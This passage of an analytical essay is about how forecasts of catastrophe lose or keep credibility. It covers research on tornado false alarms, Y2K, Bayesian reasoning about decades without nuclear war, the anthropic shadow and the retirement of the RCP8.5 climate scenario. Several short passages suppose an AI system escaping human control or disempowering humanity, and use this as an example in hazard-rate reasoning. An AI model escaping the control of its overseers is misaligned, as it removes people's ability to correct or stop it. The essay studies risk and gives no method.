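Rode and Fischbeck analysed only the forecasts, so their study doesn't show whether the expired ones reduced trust in scientists. Researchers know more about how people react to false alarms for tornadoes. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the warned area during the warning period. This proportion is called the false-alarm ratio.

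*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the best evidence that false alarms are dangerous. It compares tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings had been false alarms. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in that share (roughly the typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. The study did not measure whether anyone ignored a warning, so something else about places with many false alarms could make tornadoes deadlier there.

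For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had actually done. Where a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18 percent lower, and the odds of taking shelter were about 39 percent lower.

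Yet the people surveyed didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. When asked to rate their frequency from 1 to 10, 65 percent chose 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas had been false. Their ratings did not predict whether they acted, so it is hard to see how false alarms could have changed their behaviour by making them distrust warnings.

Chance differences between the counties may explain part of the result. Each county had only one ratio, so the comparison rests on 17 places rather than 804 independent cases. Some counties had just experienced a violent tornado and others none, but the statistical model did not include storm strength. Only 11 percent of sampled households responded. Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution.

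A larger survey in the American Southeast found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults online in 2016 and matched them to their counties' false alarm records. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who take shelter every time notice more of the false alarms.

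The survey would have had trouble detecting a moderate effect, since the share of warnings that were false was high almost everywhere. It averaged about 88 percent, and about 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been false. The survey also relied on participants' own reports of their behaviour, sometimes made long after the storm. But after a false alarm they felt more relief and gratitude and not more anger, which doesn't fit the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Fifty-eight percent expected to be more likely to follow the next warning, though 38 percent expected to second-guess it.

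False alarms probably make some people less responsive, but most of them seem willing to forgive a forecaster who is wrong more often than right. They may be less forgiving when a warning seems baseless. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of weather that did not occur, while 35 percent described a warning given without good reason, including a few who accused forecasters of lying.

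Avoiding false alarms creates other risks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning. This makes them more likely to miss a tornado and leaves residents less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice affect casualties about equally, so reducing one by increasing the other would save no lives. Emergency officials face the same choice, and Mackie (2016) warns in *‘Deaf Ears'* that they may be tempted to play down a threat or delay a warning for fear of tiring the public.

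### Whether stating a probability helps

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. They saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation, and paid a large penalty if they did not salt and the temperature fell below freezing. The share of false alarms varied between groups. Very high and very low shares both led to worse decisions, but reducing the share slightly made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast made participants more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

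Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, suggest why probabilities help. They had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which each player either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. In one version, protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of a loss was above 75 percent. The average chance was 50 percent, so taking the risk was the sensible default. Players saw either the probability for each round, advice such as "take the cost", both, or neither.

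Advice alone was better at keeping players to the default, while probabilities were better at getting them to abandon it when they should. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the false certainty of plain advice. When the chance of a loss is 80 percent, the advice to pay is correct, but in one round out of five no loss occurs. A player who saw only the advice may then think the adviser made a mistake, whereas one who saw "80 percent" has less reason to. Giving players both advice and probabilities kept most of the advantages of each.

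More alarming language does not guarantee that people will act. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, notes that 40 percent of residents disobeyed mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, although officials had warned them of "certain death".

### From frequent warnings to a catastrophe nobody has seen

Expired forecasts of a catastrophe could damage credibility more than false alarms about tornadoes do. About a quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, so people regularly see the warnings proved right, whereas nobody has seen a forecast of nuclear war between great powers come true. LeClerc also reviews evidence that people judge an uncertain event less likely when they have experienced its outcomes than when they have only read its probability, perhaps especially after repeated false alarms. For a catastrophe that has never happened,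 the only outcome people have experienced is that it didn't occur.

People undercount predictions that fail. Lim and colleagues found that residents put the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms at 39 percent on average, less than half the real figure. Someone who read in 2005 that disaster would strike by 2020 had probably forgotten the date long before it arrived. But climate policy, unlike tornado warnings, has opponents who keep lists of failed predictions and publish them whenever a new prediction appears.

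A single agency issues American tornado warnings, so a mistake counts against the people who will issue the next one. Warnings of catastrophe come from scientists, campaigners, celebrities and company executives, and a listener may blame a climate modeller for a celebrity's failed prediction. The consequences of believing a false alarm also differ. Taking shelter from a tornado takes a family half an hour, whereas a country that had closed down an industry because of a failed forecast would probably not be grateful for the warning.

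The numbers from tornado research therefore can't be used to estimate how much trust people will lose when a forecast of catastrophe expires. The advantage of stating a probability is more likely to carry over, because the calculation above and both experiments support it. But the students in the experiments saw the result of every decision and could learn what "80 percent" meant in practice, and no one can learn what "10 percent this century" means in that way.

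### Warnings that succeed and look false

A warning can also lose credibility because people acted on it. If the precautions work, the disaster doesn't happen, and the warning looks like a false alarm. People often call this the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose coined that term to describe how a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it.

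The year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is the usual example. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would confuse 2000 with 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them, at enormous cost. A centre backed by the United Nations tracked preparations around the world, and Russia and the United States worked together to prevent a computer fault from setting off a false warning of a missile attack. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that experts had invented or exaggerated the danger.

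Sceptics argue that much of the spending was unnecessary, because Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious failures. Defenders reply that these countries depended less on old computer systems and could use corrections that others had already paid for. They also point to errors that the preparations missed. In Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

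The Y2K bug was real, since programmers could produce failures by setting a computer's clock forward. The doubt is about how much of the repair work had to be done in advance. Banks and power companies could hardly risk waiting for failures, but many smaller organisations could have repaired their systems afterwards for less money. That is much easier to see now than in 1997, when few managers knew which of their systems mattered.

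Both sides of the Y2K debate can compare places that heeded the warning more with places that heeded it less. No such comparison exists for a catastrophe that would affect the whole world at once, so anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster, even if it didn't.

A forecaster who makes that claim should be able to show that the warning led to specific precautions and that these removed the danger, as programmers can for Y2K. Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whom Rode and Fischbeck also name as a serial failed forecaster, can't show this for his best-known prediction. He wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not occur, largely because farmers adopted more productive crops that breeders had started developing well before his book appeared.

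### Judging forecasters only on disasters

After a disaster, journalists tend to look for someone who predicted it. *The Forecaster's Dilemma*, from climatechange.ie, explains that an accurate prediction of an extreme event does not show that the forecaster or their method is better than others. If the public judges forecasters only on the disasters that happen, their best strategy is to always predict disaster.

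Suppose disasters strike in five out of 100 years. An alarmist predicts one with certainty every year. A careful forecaster gives a 30 percent chance in ten risky years, three of which bring disasters, and a 2 percent chance in the other ninety, two of which do. Anyone who looks back only at the five disasters will find that the alarmist predicted all of them, while the careful forecaster never gave more than a 30 percent chance.

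A fair test includes the years without a disaster. One common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a disaster, 0 for none) and averages the result over all the years, so a lower score is better. The alarmist scores 0.95 and the careful forecaster about 0.04. But someone who says every year that nothing will happen scores 0.05, nearly as good as the careful forecaster. When disasters are rare, even a fair test needs a very long record to distinguish a skilled forecaster from a complacent one.

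With a catastrophe that has never happened, the bias runs in the opposite direction, because a record of only quiet years makes anyone who always denies the danger appear right. Rode and Fischbeck want climate scientists to build a record on smaller matters by making regular, short-term forecasts of many variables, with stated uncertainties, so that the public can check their accuracy. This would usefully show whether a forecaster is honest about uncertainty, but much less about whether the same person can foresee the collapse of a civilisation, which takes a different skill from predicting next year's sea ice.

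### Whether AI warnings cry wolf

Some critics say that warnings about AI repeat an old pattern in which people expect every major technology to end the world. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, an investor gave trains and electricity as examples. Other critics say the warnings have already proved wrong, because companies keep releasing more powerful systems and the world has not ended.

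Past fears about trains and electricity are a weak comparison for warnings about AI. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains would injure passengers' brains and drive some of them mad. New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric cables after a lineman died in the overhead wires in 1889. These were fears of local harm, and the fear of overhead wires was quite reasonable. In 2008 some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but physicists overwhelmingly said it was safe. With AI, some of the field's leading researchers are giving the warnings.

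But this reply depends partly on the examples chosen. Ehrlich was a professor at a leading university, and Snow had trained as a physicist. Experts have confidently predicted catastrophes and been wrong, so their involvement makes a warning more credible without making it reliable.

People who say AI warnings have already failed usually mistake precautions for predictions. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, saying it was concerned about misuse such as automated disinformation. It released the full model that November, and critics still cite the episode as a false alarm about doomsday. The May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI gave no date. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that year that AI would be smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fully expire before 2043.

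Someone who wants rules against a 5 percent risk expects that nothing will probably happen, so they aren't refuted when nothing does. Still, bad proposals can damage credibility much as bad predictions do. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict controls starting at a level of computing power that publicly available models had already passed. Nobody had predicted that those models would cause a catastrophe, but the proposal made them sound dangerous, and they turned out not to be.

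Other people avoid expired predictions by giving no dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for some two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, has repeatedly declined to say when. This is defensible if the timing really is unpredictable, but it also means that years without a catastrophe can never count against his warning, which gives listeners good reason to be wary of it.

YouGov found about as much concern about extinction by AI in the spring of 2026 as three years earlier, so there is little sign so far that people have stopped listening to warnings. But these polls barely test the cry-wolf effect, because few well-known predictions of an AI catastrophe had expired by then.

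More predictions will reach their dates in the next decade, even though some forecasters have already moved theirs. People who campaign against AI development disagree about how to prepare for this. Some argue that hedged language never produces urgent political action, and that losing credibility is a minor harm if the danger is close. Others want every predicted date to include its uncertainty, and accept that critics will be right to accuse them of crying wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity exists by about 2035. The calculation above favours caution unless the catastrophe is imminent.

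## What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Years without a catastrophe can be evidence against a warning even if it gave no date. If nuclear war had a high chance of breaking out every year, it would probably have happened by now, and each further year without one makes such a high risk harder to believe. The same reasoning can badly mislead when a danger has only just appeared or has not appeared yet.

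### Updating a constant hazard rate

The hazard rate is the probability per year that an event occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. The simplest assumption is that it stays constant. If the rate is λ, the chance of T years in a row without the event is

exp(−λT)

which shrinks as either the rate or the number of years grows. There has been no nuclear war, here meaning the use of nuclear weapons in a war in which more than one side has them, in the 81 years since 1945. At a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of such a long peace is 44 percent, so it would not have taken unusual luck. Yet 1 percent a year is a frightening rate. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, points out that a child born today would then be more likely than not to live through a nuclear war.

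Suppose someone in 1945 considered three hazard rates equally likely: 0.1, 1 and 3 percent a year. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each rate by the chance of 81 years without a catastrophe at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

| Hazard rate | Belief in 1945 | Chance of 81 quiet years | Belief in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 33% | 92% | 63% |
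| 1% a year | 33% | 44% | 31% |
| 3% a year | 33% | 9% | 6% |

The average hazard rate falls from about 1.4 percent a year to 0.55 percent. The chance of a nuclear war in the next 50 years falls from 41 to 20 percent, though 20 percent is still high.

The 81 years without nuclear war are good evidence that the annual risk is below 3 percent, but they do little to show that it is as low as 0.01 percent. So long a period without war is about ten times as likely if the annual risk is 0.1 percent as if it is 3 percent, but only twice as likely as if it is 1 percent. It is very likely at both 0.1 and 0.01 percent, so it barely helps to distinguish between them. The belief that deterrence has made nuclear war practically impossible therefore needs other evidence to support it.

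The estimate also depends on what a person believed before the peace began. Someone who considered every possible rate equally plausible, however high, would end up with an average of one divided by the number of quiet years, or 1.2 percent a year. The person who reached 0.55 percent, less than half that, had the same evidence but had started by giving a third of their belief to a very low rate.

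### The rule of three

If an event has not happened in T years, statisticians can put an upper 95 percent bound of about 3/T on its yearly rate without choosing starting beliefs. At that rate, the chance of seeing no events in T years is exp(−3), or about 5 percent, and at any higher rate it is smaller. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a bad reaction, the upper bound on the reaction rate is about 1 in 500.

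For nuclear war, the upper bound is 3/81, or 3.7 percent a year, which would mean a war every 27 years on average. The bound is this high because 81 years without a nuclear war is a short record for judging a rare event. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 300 years without one, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would take 3,000. The record is strong evidence only against rates above the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of the risk.

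Natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, have a far longer record. Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) discusses a model that uses the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 on the annual probability of extinction from natural causes. This bound is reassuring about asteroids, but not about nuclear weapons, which have existed for about 0.04 percent of that time.

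### Dangers that begin late

The calculation for nuclear war counted every year since 1945, but a war between two nuclear powers was impossible until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The absence of such a war in those first four years is therefore no evidence about which of the three hazard rates is correct. Hellman starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955, and using his date raises the upper bound from 3.7 to 4.2 percent.

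This correction is small for nuclear war, but it can remove all the evidence about a risk that begins only when somebody crosses a threshold. Nobody can release an engineered pathogen before someone builds it, so past centuries without an engineered pandemic provide no evidence about how dangerous such a pathogen would be. Similarly, an AI system can't escape human control before it has the abilities to do so. Critics who point out that companies keep releasing more powerful systems without disaster have some evidence about systems like those already released, but very little about a system that can do things none of its predecessors could.

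Often nobody knows whether the threshold is in the past or the future. Suppose that a new technology has caused no catastrophe in ten years. Once it is capable of causing one, the hazard rate will be either 1 percent or 20 percent a year, and an observer initially considers these equally likely. The technology may have crossed the threshold ten years ago, two years ago or not at all, again with equal chances. If the rate is 20 percent, the chance of ten quiet years is

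(exp(−2) + exp(−0.4) + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.60

If the rate is 1 percent, the chance is

(exp(−0.1) + exp(−0.02) + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.96

The observer's belief in the higher rate should therefore fall from 50 percent to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.96), or about 38 percent. It would fall much further if the observer knew that the danger had been present all along:

| When the technology crossed the threshold | Belief in the 20% rate after ten quiet years |
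|---|---|
| Ten years ago | 13% |
| Two years ago | 41% |
| Not yet | 50% |
| Unknown | 38% |

The quiet decade also raises the observer's belief that the threshold is still ahead, from 33 to 43 percent. The chance that the technology is already very dangerous falls from 33 to 17 percent, but the chance that it would become very dangerous after crossing a future threshold rises from 17 to 21 percent. The same evidence can therefore justify worrying less about the present and slightly more about the future.

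### Hazards that change

A hazard can also grow gradually. The chance of a quiet record then depends on the sum of the past yearly rates, so the record limits only that sum. Suppose a hazard has doubled every ten years, as might happen with a technology that more and more people can use. Most of the total comes from recent years, so 81 quiet years provide only as much evidence as about 14 quiet years at today's rate. This raises the upper bound on today's rate from 3.7 percent a year to about 21 percent.

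The bound on today's rate is lower if the hazard has been falling. If the hazard has halved every 20 years since 1945, the bound is only about 0.7 percent, because the world has already survived a much more dangerous period.

The long peace since 1945 is some evidence that war between great powers has become less likely, but not nearly enough to establish it. By one common count, great powers fought each other about twice a century over the last few centuries. If that rate had not changed in 1945, there would still be about a 20 percent chance of no such war by 2026.

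The hazard can also vary greatly from month to month. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10 percent of the total risk over the 66 years from 1955, though it was only 0.13 percent of that time. He still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody can predict when the next such month will come. A constant rate is reasonable for an average over several decades, but it is much less useful to a government in the middle of a crisis, which needs to know the risk that week.

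### Near misses as data

Hellman compares each year to the toss of a coin that lands on heads if there is a nuclear war. Every toss since 1955 has come up tails, but in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the coin teetered on its edge first. Counting only the years without a nuclear war ignores that near miss, which is evidence about how likely such a war is.

The supersonic airliner Concorde shows how this evidence can help. It had never had a fatal accident until July 2000, when a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had been failing at roughly 10 to 100 times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than one in ten of these failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have used data from other aircraft to estimate how likely a leak was to cause a fire, and the fire a crash.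 Hellman thinks such an analysis might well have grounded the fleet before the crash, though the right chain of events is much easier to identify afterwards.

The same method gives a hazard rate for nuclear war by multiplying the rate of initial confrontations by the chance of each later step. In 2008 Hellman applied it to crises like the Cuban one:

1. Events that could start such a crisis occur at a rate of 6 percent a year.
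2. One in three of these events leads to a major crisis.
3. A major crisis has a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon.
4. That use has a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to full-scale nuclear war.

Hellman's calculation gives a risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, includes this result among four attempts to quantify the risk. The first two figures in the calculation are based on only three events, one of which became a major crisis. The last two are based on judgement and account for the whole 25-fold range in the result. Hellman's more recent estimate, which isn't limited to crises over Cuba, is on the order of 1 percent a year.

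*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) considers three routes to nuclear war: an international crisis, an accident or misperception, and the escalation of a conventional war. It puts the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 percent. If the risk was constant, that implies a rate above 1 percent a year, which is similar to Hellman's conclusion. Lundgren and Hellman drew on much of the same history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates would be.

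### Why the number of near misses settles little

The number of near misses depends on what counts as one. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 in *Too Close for Comfort*, four of them in the autumn of 1962. They leave out accidents with weapons. They also leave out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they focus on misperception and think that deliberate hedging by both sides drove the escalation there. Hellman includes Berlin. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) list 60 incidents in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, including the Second World War.

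A longer list of incidents that could have led to nuclear war doesn't automatically mean a higher risk. If 13 incidents all ended without nuclear war, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that such an incident leads to war is about 21 percent. With 59 incidents, it is only about 5 percent. Multiplying these figures by the number of incidents per year gives bounds of 3.3 and 3.6 percent a year, almost the same as the 3.7 percent calculated from the number of years without nuclear war alone. The yearly bounds are similar because each additional incident is another opportunity for war, but its peaceful end also lowers the bound on the chance that any one incident leads to war.

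Near misses add information only if somebody can judge how close each one came to catastrophe. Experts disagree about that, so Baum and colleagues decline to rate the incidents they study. They contrast Lewis and colleagues, who believe that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, with Tertrais, who believes that none has come quite close since 1945 (*“On the brink”—really?*, 2017).

One incident can support either view. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, Arkhipov helped calm the commander, and the submarine was never close to firing. Hellman suggests that, if the first version is right, the chance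 of a launch was around 25 percent, because one of two officers wanted to use the weapon, but that estimate rests on a very small sample.

The peace does limit how dangerous the incidents can have been as a group. The following figures apply the same chance of nuclear war to each of the 13 cases and treat them as independent:

| Chance that each incident would end in nuclear war | Chance of surviving all 13 | Average hazard over 81 years |
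|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 0.16% a year |
| 10% | 25% | 1.6% a year |
| 25% | 2% | 4.0% a year |

If each of the 13 incidents had independently carried a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 2 percent. A single incident could plausibly have been that dangerous, since President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the four cases from autumn 1962 arose from the same confrontation.

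The record of near misses is also incomplete. Americans did not learn until 1992 that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Lewis and colleagues note that little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, and warn against concluding that there were none. Near misses can still be evidence of danger, even though people sometimes find them reassuring.

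### The anthropic shadow

The historical record people study cannot include their own extinction. The calculations so far have assumed that this does not distort the evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes the world look safer than it is. They call the part of history that no survivor could observe the "anthropic shadow".

Their example is a volcanic supereruption with a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years. Humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. If P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance of surviving one, then the probability that survivors will find an eruption in their past is

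PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.09

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, the true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as survivors would estimate from history. If eruptions always killed everyone, people would never find one in their past, however often eruptions happened. They conclude that nobody should have any confidence in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly end humanity.

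The argument applies mainly to natural hazards whose frequency is estimated from the Earth's own record, including asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. Evidence from outside that record, such as telescope counts of asteroids, reduces the problem. Ćirković and colleagues think the Earth's distant past is usually little help in assessing human-made hazards.

The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had reasoned that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply with the same argument, that if such collisions had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice.

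Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, used the Earth's age to try to avoid the problem. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because intelligent life would have had time to evolve there before a catastrophe destroyed them. But the Earth formed relatively late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that such catastrophes happen on average no more than once every 2.5 billion years.

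### Thomas's objection

Thomas argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. In his view, people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

He illustrates this with a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, which normally isn't evidence about whether the pond contains small ones. But if she knows that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. She couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, so that can't be what makes her evidence useless in the first.

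According to Thomas, the shadow argument leaves out the evidence that humanity has survived at all. His point is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that geologists find one supereruption in the last 11 periods and that humanity had a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. The true chance of an eruption per period could be 1 in 2 or 1 in 11:

| Evidence | Its chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Its chance if the rate is 1 in 11 |
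|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| There was one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 10% |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% |

Given that humanity survived, finding only one eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1, which is the effect behind the shadow argument. But survival itself favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1, so the combined evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The best estimate is the frequency in the record, 1 in 11. Thomas compares ignoring the evidence from survival to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

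The algebra explains why the two effects balance. With an eruption chance of p and a survival chance of q, the chance of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

The last term does not contain p, so it multiplies the chance by the same amount for every possible eruption rate. Removing it leaves the ordinary formula for estimating the bias of a coin.

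Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose existence never depended on what happened on Earth. If she learns that Earth has had few eruptions, she can reasonably infer that eruptions are rare. A human with the same geological records has the same evidence, except that each knows which of the two they are. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should affect anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

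His argument assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the usual way, even when an event affects how many people will ever live. He expects others to dispute this. A rival approach starts with someone who doesn't yet know who they are or when they are living. Learning this can then favour histories with fewer people, and therefore more frequent catastrophes. Without such an approach, the shadow argument is hard to reconcile with the algebra.

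The same objection applies to Tegmark and Bostrom's use of the Earth's age. Thomas argues that they should also have considered that no such catastrophe has reached the Earth in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Including this strengthens their result from one catastrophe every 2.5 billion years to one every 4.5 billion, which again follows from the rule of three.

The dispute matters little for nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors to record it. It matters more for a danger that would kill everyone, as some people believe advanced AI could. Nobody would survive to see a forecast of extinction come true, but if Thomas is right, each year without extinction is still evidence against a high yearly risk, provided the danger was present that year.

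### When silence is evidence

The absence of a catastrophe is evidence against a hypothesis only if one would probably have happened by now were the hypothesis true. A simple test is to multiply the hypothesis's hazard rate by the number of years the danger has existed, which gives m, the number of catastrophes expected by now under the hypothesis. The absence of a catastrophe then multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by exp(−m), relative to a rival hypothesis under which none could have happened yet.

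| Hypothesis | Years of danger | Expected catastrophes (m) | Effect of silence on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters cause human extinction at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year | 200,000 | 20 | Divides them by about 500 million |
| Nuclear war has a hazard rate of 3% a year | 81 | 2.4 | Divides them by about 11 |
| Nuclear war has a hazard rate of 0.1% a year | 81 | 0.08 | Reduces them by 8% |
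| AI became capable of escaping control one year ago, with a hazard rate of 10% a year | 1 | 0.1 | Reduces them by 10% |
| A pathogen that nobody has built yet would be extremely dangerous | 0 | 0 | None |

As a rough rule, the absence of a catastrophe is strong evidence against the claimed rate when m, the expected number of catastrophes, is 3 or more, moderate evidence when m is around 1, and almost no evidence when m is below 0.1. If the hazard has changed, m should be the sum of the yearly rates over the whole period. If a warning gives neither a rate nor a starting date, m can't be calculated, so supporters can't claim that the absence of a catastrophe is consistent with a high risk, and critics can't claim that it refutes one.

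When m is small, waiting will eventually provide better evidence, but people are exposed to the danger while they wait. Until then, the case for or against the warning has to rest on what people can observe before a catastrophe, such as near misses, experiments and indicators.

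## How the highest climate emissions scenario was used and retired

People can observe far more before a climate catastrophe than before a nuclear war, because researchers measure greenhouse gas emissions every year. That let them compare RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario climate modellers used in the 2010s, with actual emissions long before the scenario ended in 2100. In April 2026 the scientists who design these scenarios judged emissions that high implausible and dropped them. Within weeks President Trump cited their decision as proof that climate science had been wrong.

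### What RCP8.5 assumed

Climate modellers can't know how much greenhouse gas people will emit, so they project future warming using a few scenarios that cover a wide range of emissions. In 2011 researchers published four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs) to represent the many more scenarios in the scientific literature. Each is named for the extra heating that human activity would cause by 2100, which in RCP8.5 is 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

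The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, expected about 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century under RCP8.5, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*). Carbon dioxide in the air would nearly triple, to 1,135 parts per million, according to The Week's *The worst-case climate scenario just got better*.

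The researchers chose the four levels of heating first and then asked energy modellers to find a future that would lead to each. The future that reached 8.5 watts depended on coal use growing about fivefold by 2100, or seven or eight times by other accounts, which seem to use different starting years and measures. As oil ran short, people would turn coal into liquid fuel for vehicles. Coal would keep getting cheaper to exploit while solar, wind and nuclear power stopped improving. The world's population would reach 12.3 billion, and no government would have a climate policy.

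These assumptions looked less strange in 2011 than they do now. Over the previous decade, global emissions had risen by 30 percent and coal use by nearly 50 percent, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries. Even then, RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of "baseline" scenarios, which assume no climate policy. Researchers don't publish scenarios in proportion to how likely they are, so this ranking doesn't mean emissions had a 10 percent chance of going that high.

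### How a worst case became "business as usual"

A future without climate policy was naturally called "business as usual", but there were many such baselines, and some had emissions as low as RCP4.5, the second lowest of the four pathways. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The climate scientists needed only the emissions, and many never examined the coal assumptions behind them.

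Matthew Burgess, a longstanding critic of RCP8.5, thinks much of its misuse was innocent. In Guided Civic Revival's *Thank you for your attention to this (RCP8.5) matter*, he describes telling audiences of fisheries researchers what the scenario assumed and finding that they hadn't known. High-emissions scenarios are also convenient for climate modeling because larger changes are easier to distinguish from natural variation.

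Senior scientists still defended the label in 2021. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes a former co-chair of an IPCC working group and the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who wrote that it was still completely accurate. By the label, they meant a future of fossil fuels and no climate policies. But many countries had climate policies by 2021, so having none was no longer usual.

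The label also distorted estimates of what climate policy would achieve. Michael Liebreich, who founded the research firm New Energy Finance, complains in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* that the US National Climate Assessment compared the cost of damage under RCP8.5 with the cost under RCP4.5. The population in RCP4.5 was 8.7 billion, 3.6 billion fewer than in RCP8.5, so some of the apparent benefit of cutting emissions came from its smaller population.

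Liebreich counts 105,000 works on Google Scholar that mention RCP8.5 and suspects that most of them use it inappropriately. The count can't show that, since it includes works that criticise the scenario or correctly call it a worst case.

### The 2020 critique and the replies

In 2017 the energy researchers Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that the coal boom in RCP8.5 was "exceptionally unlikely" and might exceed the coal that anyone could recover. The critique that reached most climate scientists came in January 2020, when Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked them in *Nature* to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021) shows that they compared the scenarios with projections from the International Energy Agency, whose analysts track what countries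 build and burn. Coal use had levelled off and clean energy was getting cheaper, so RCP8.5 became less plausible every year. Hausfather had written in 2019 that about 3°C of warming was the new business as usual.

In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy called RCP8.5 "neither problematic nor misleading". Schwalm and others had argued that it was the best match for total emissions so far. Liebreich objects that they got this match by adding a correction to land-use emissions, which made up for slower growth in energy emissions. Even a perfect match would have provided little evidence about the rest of the century, because RCP8.5 differs from other scenarios in the emissions growth it assumes for later decades.

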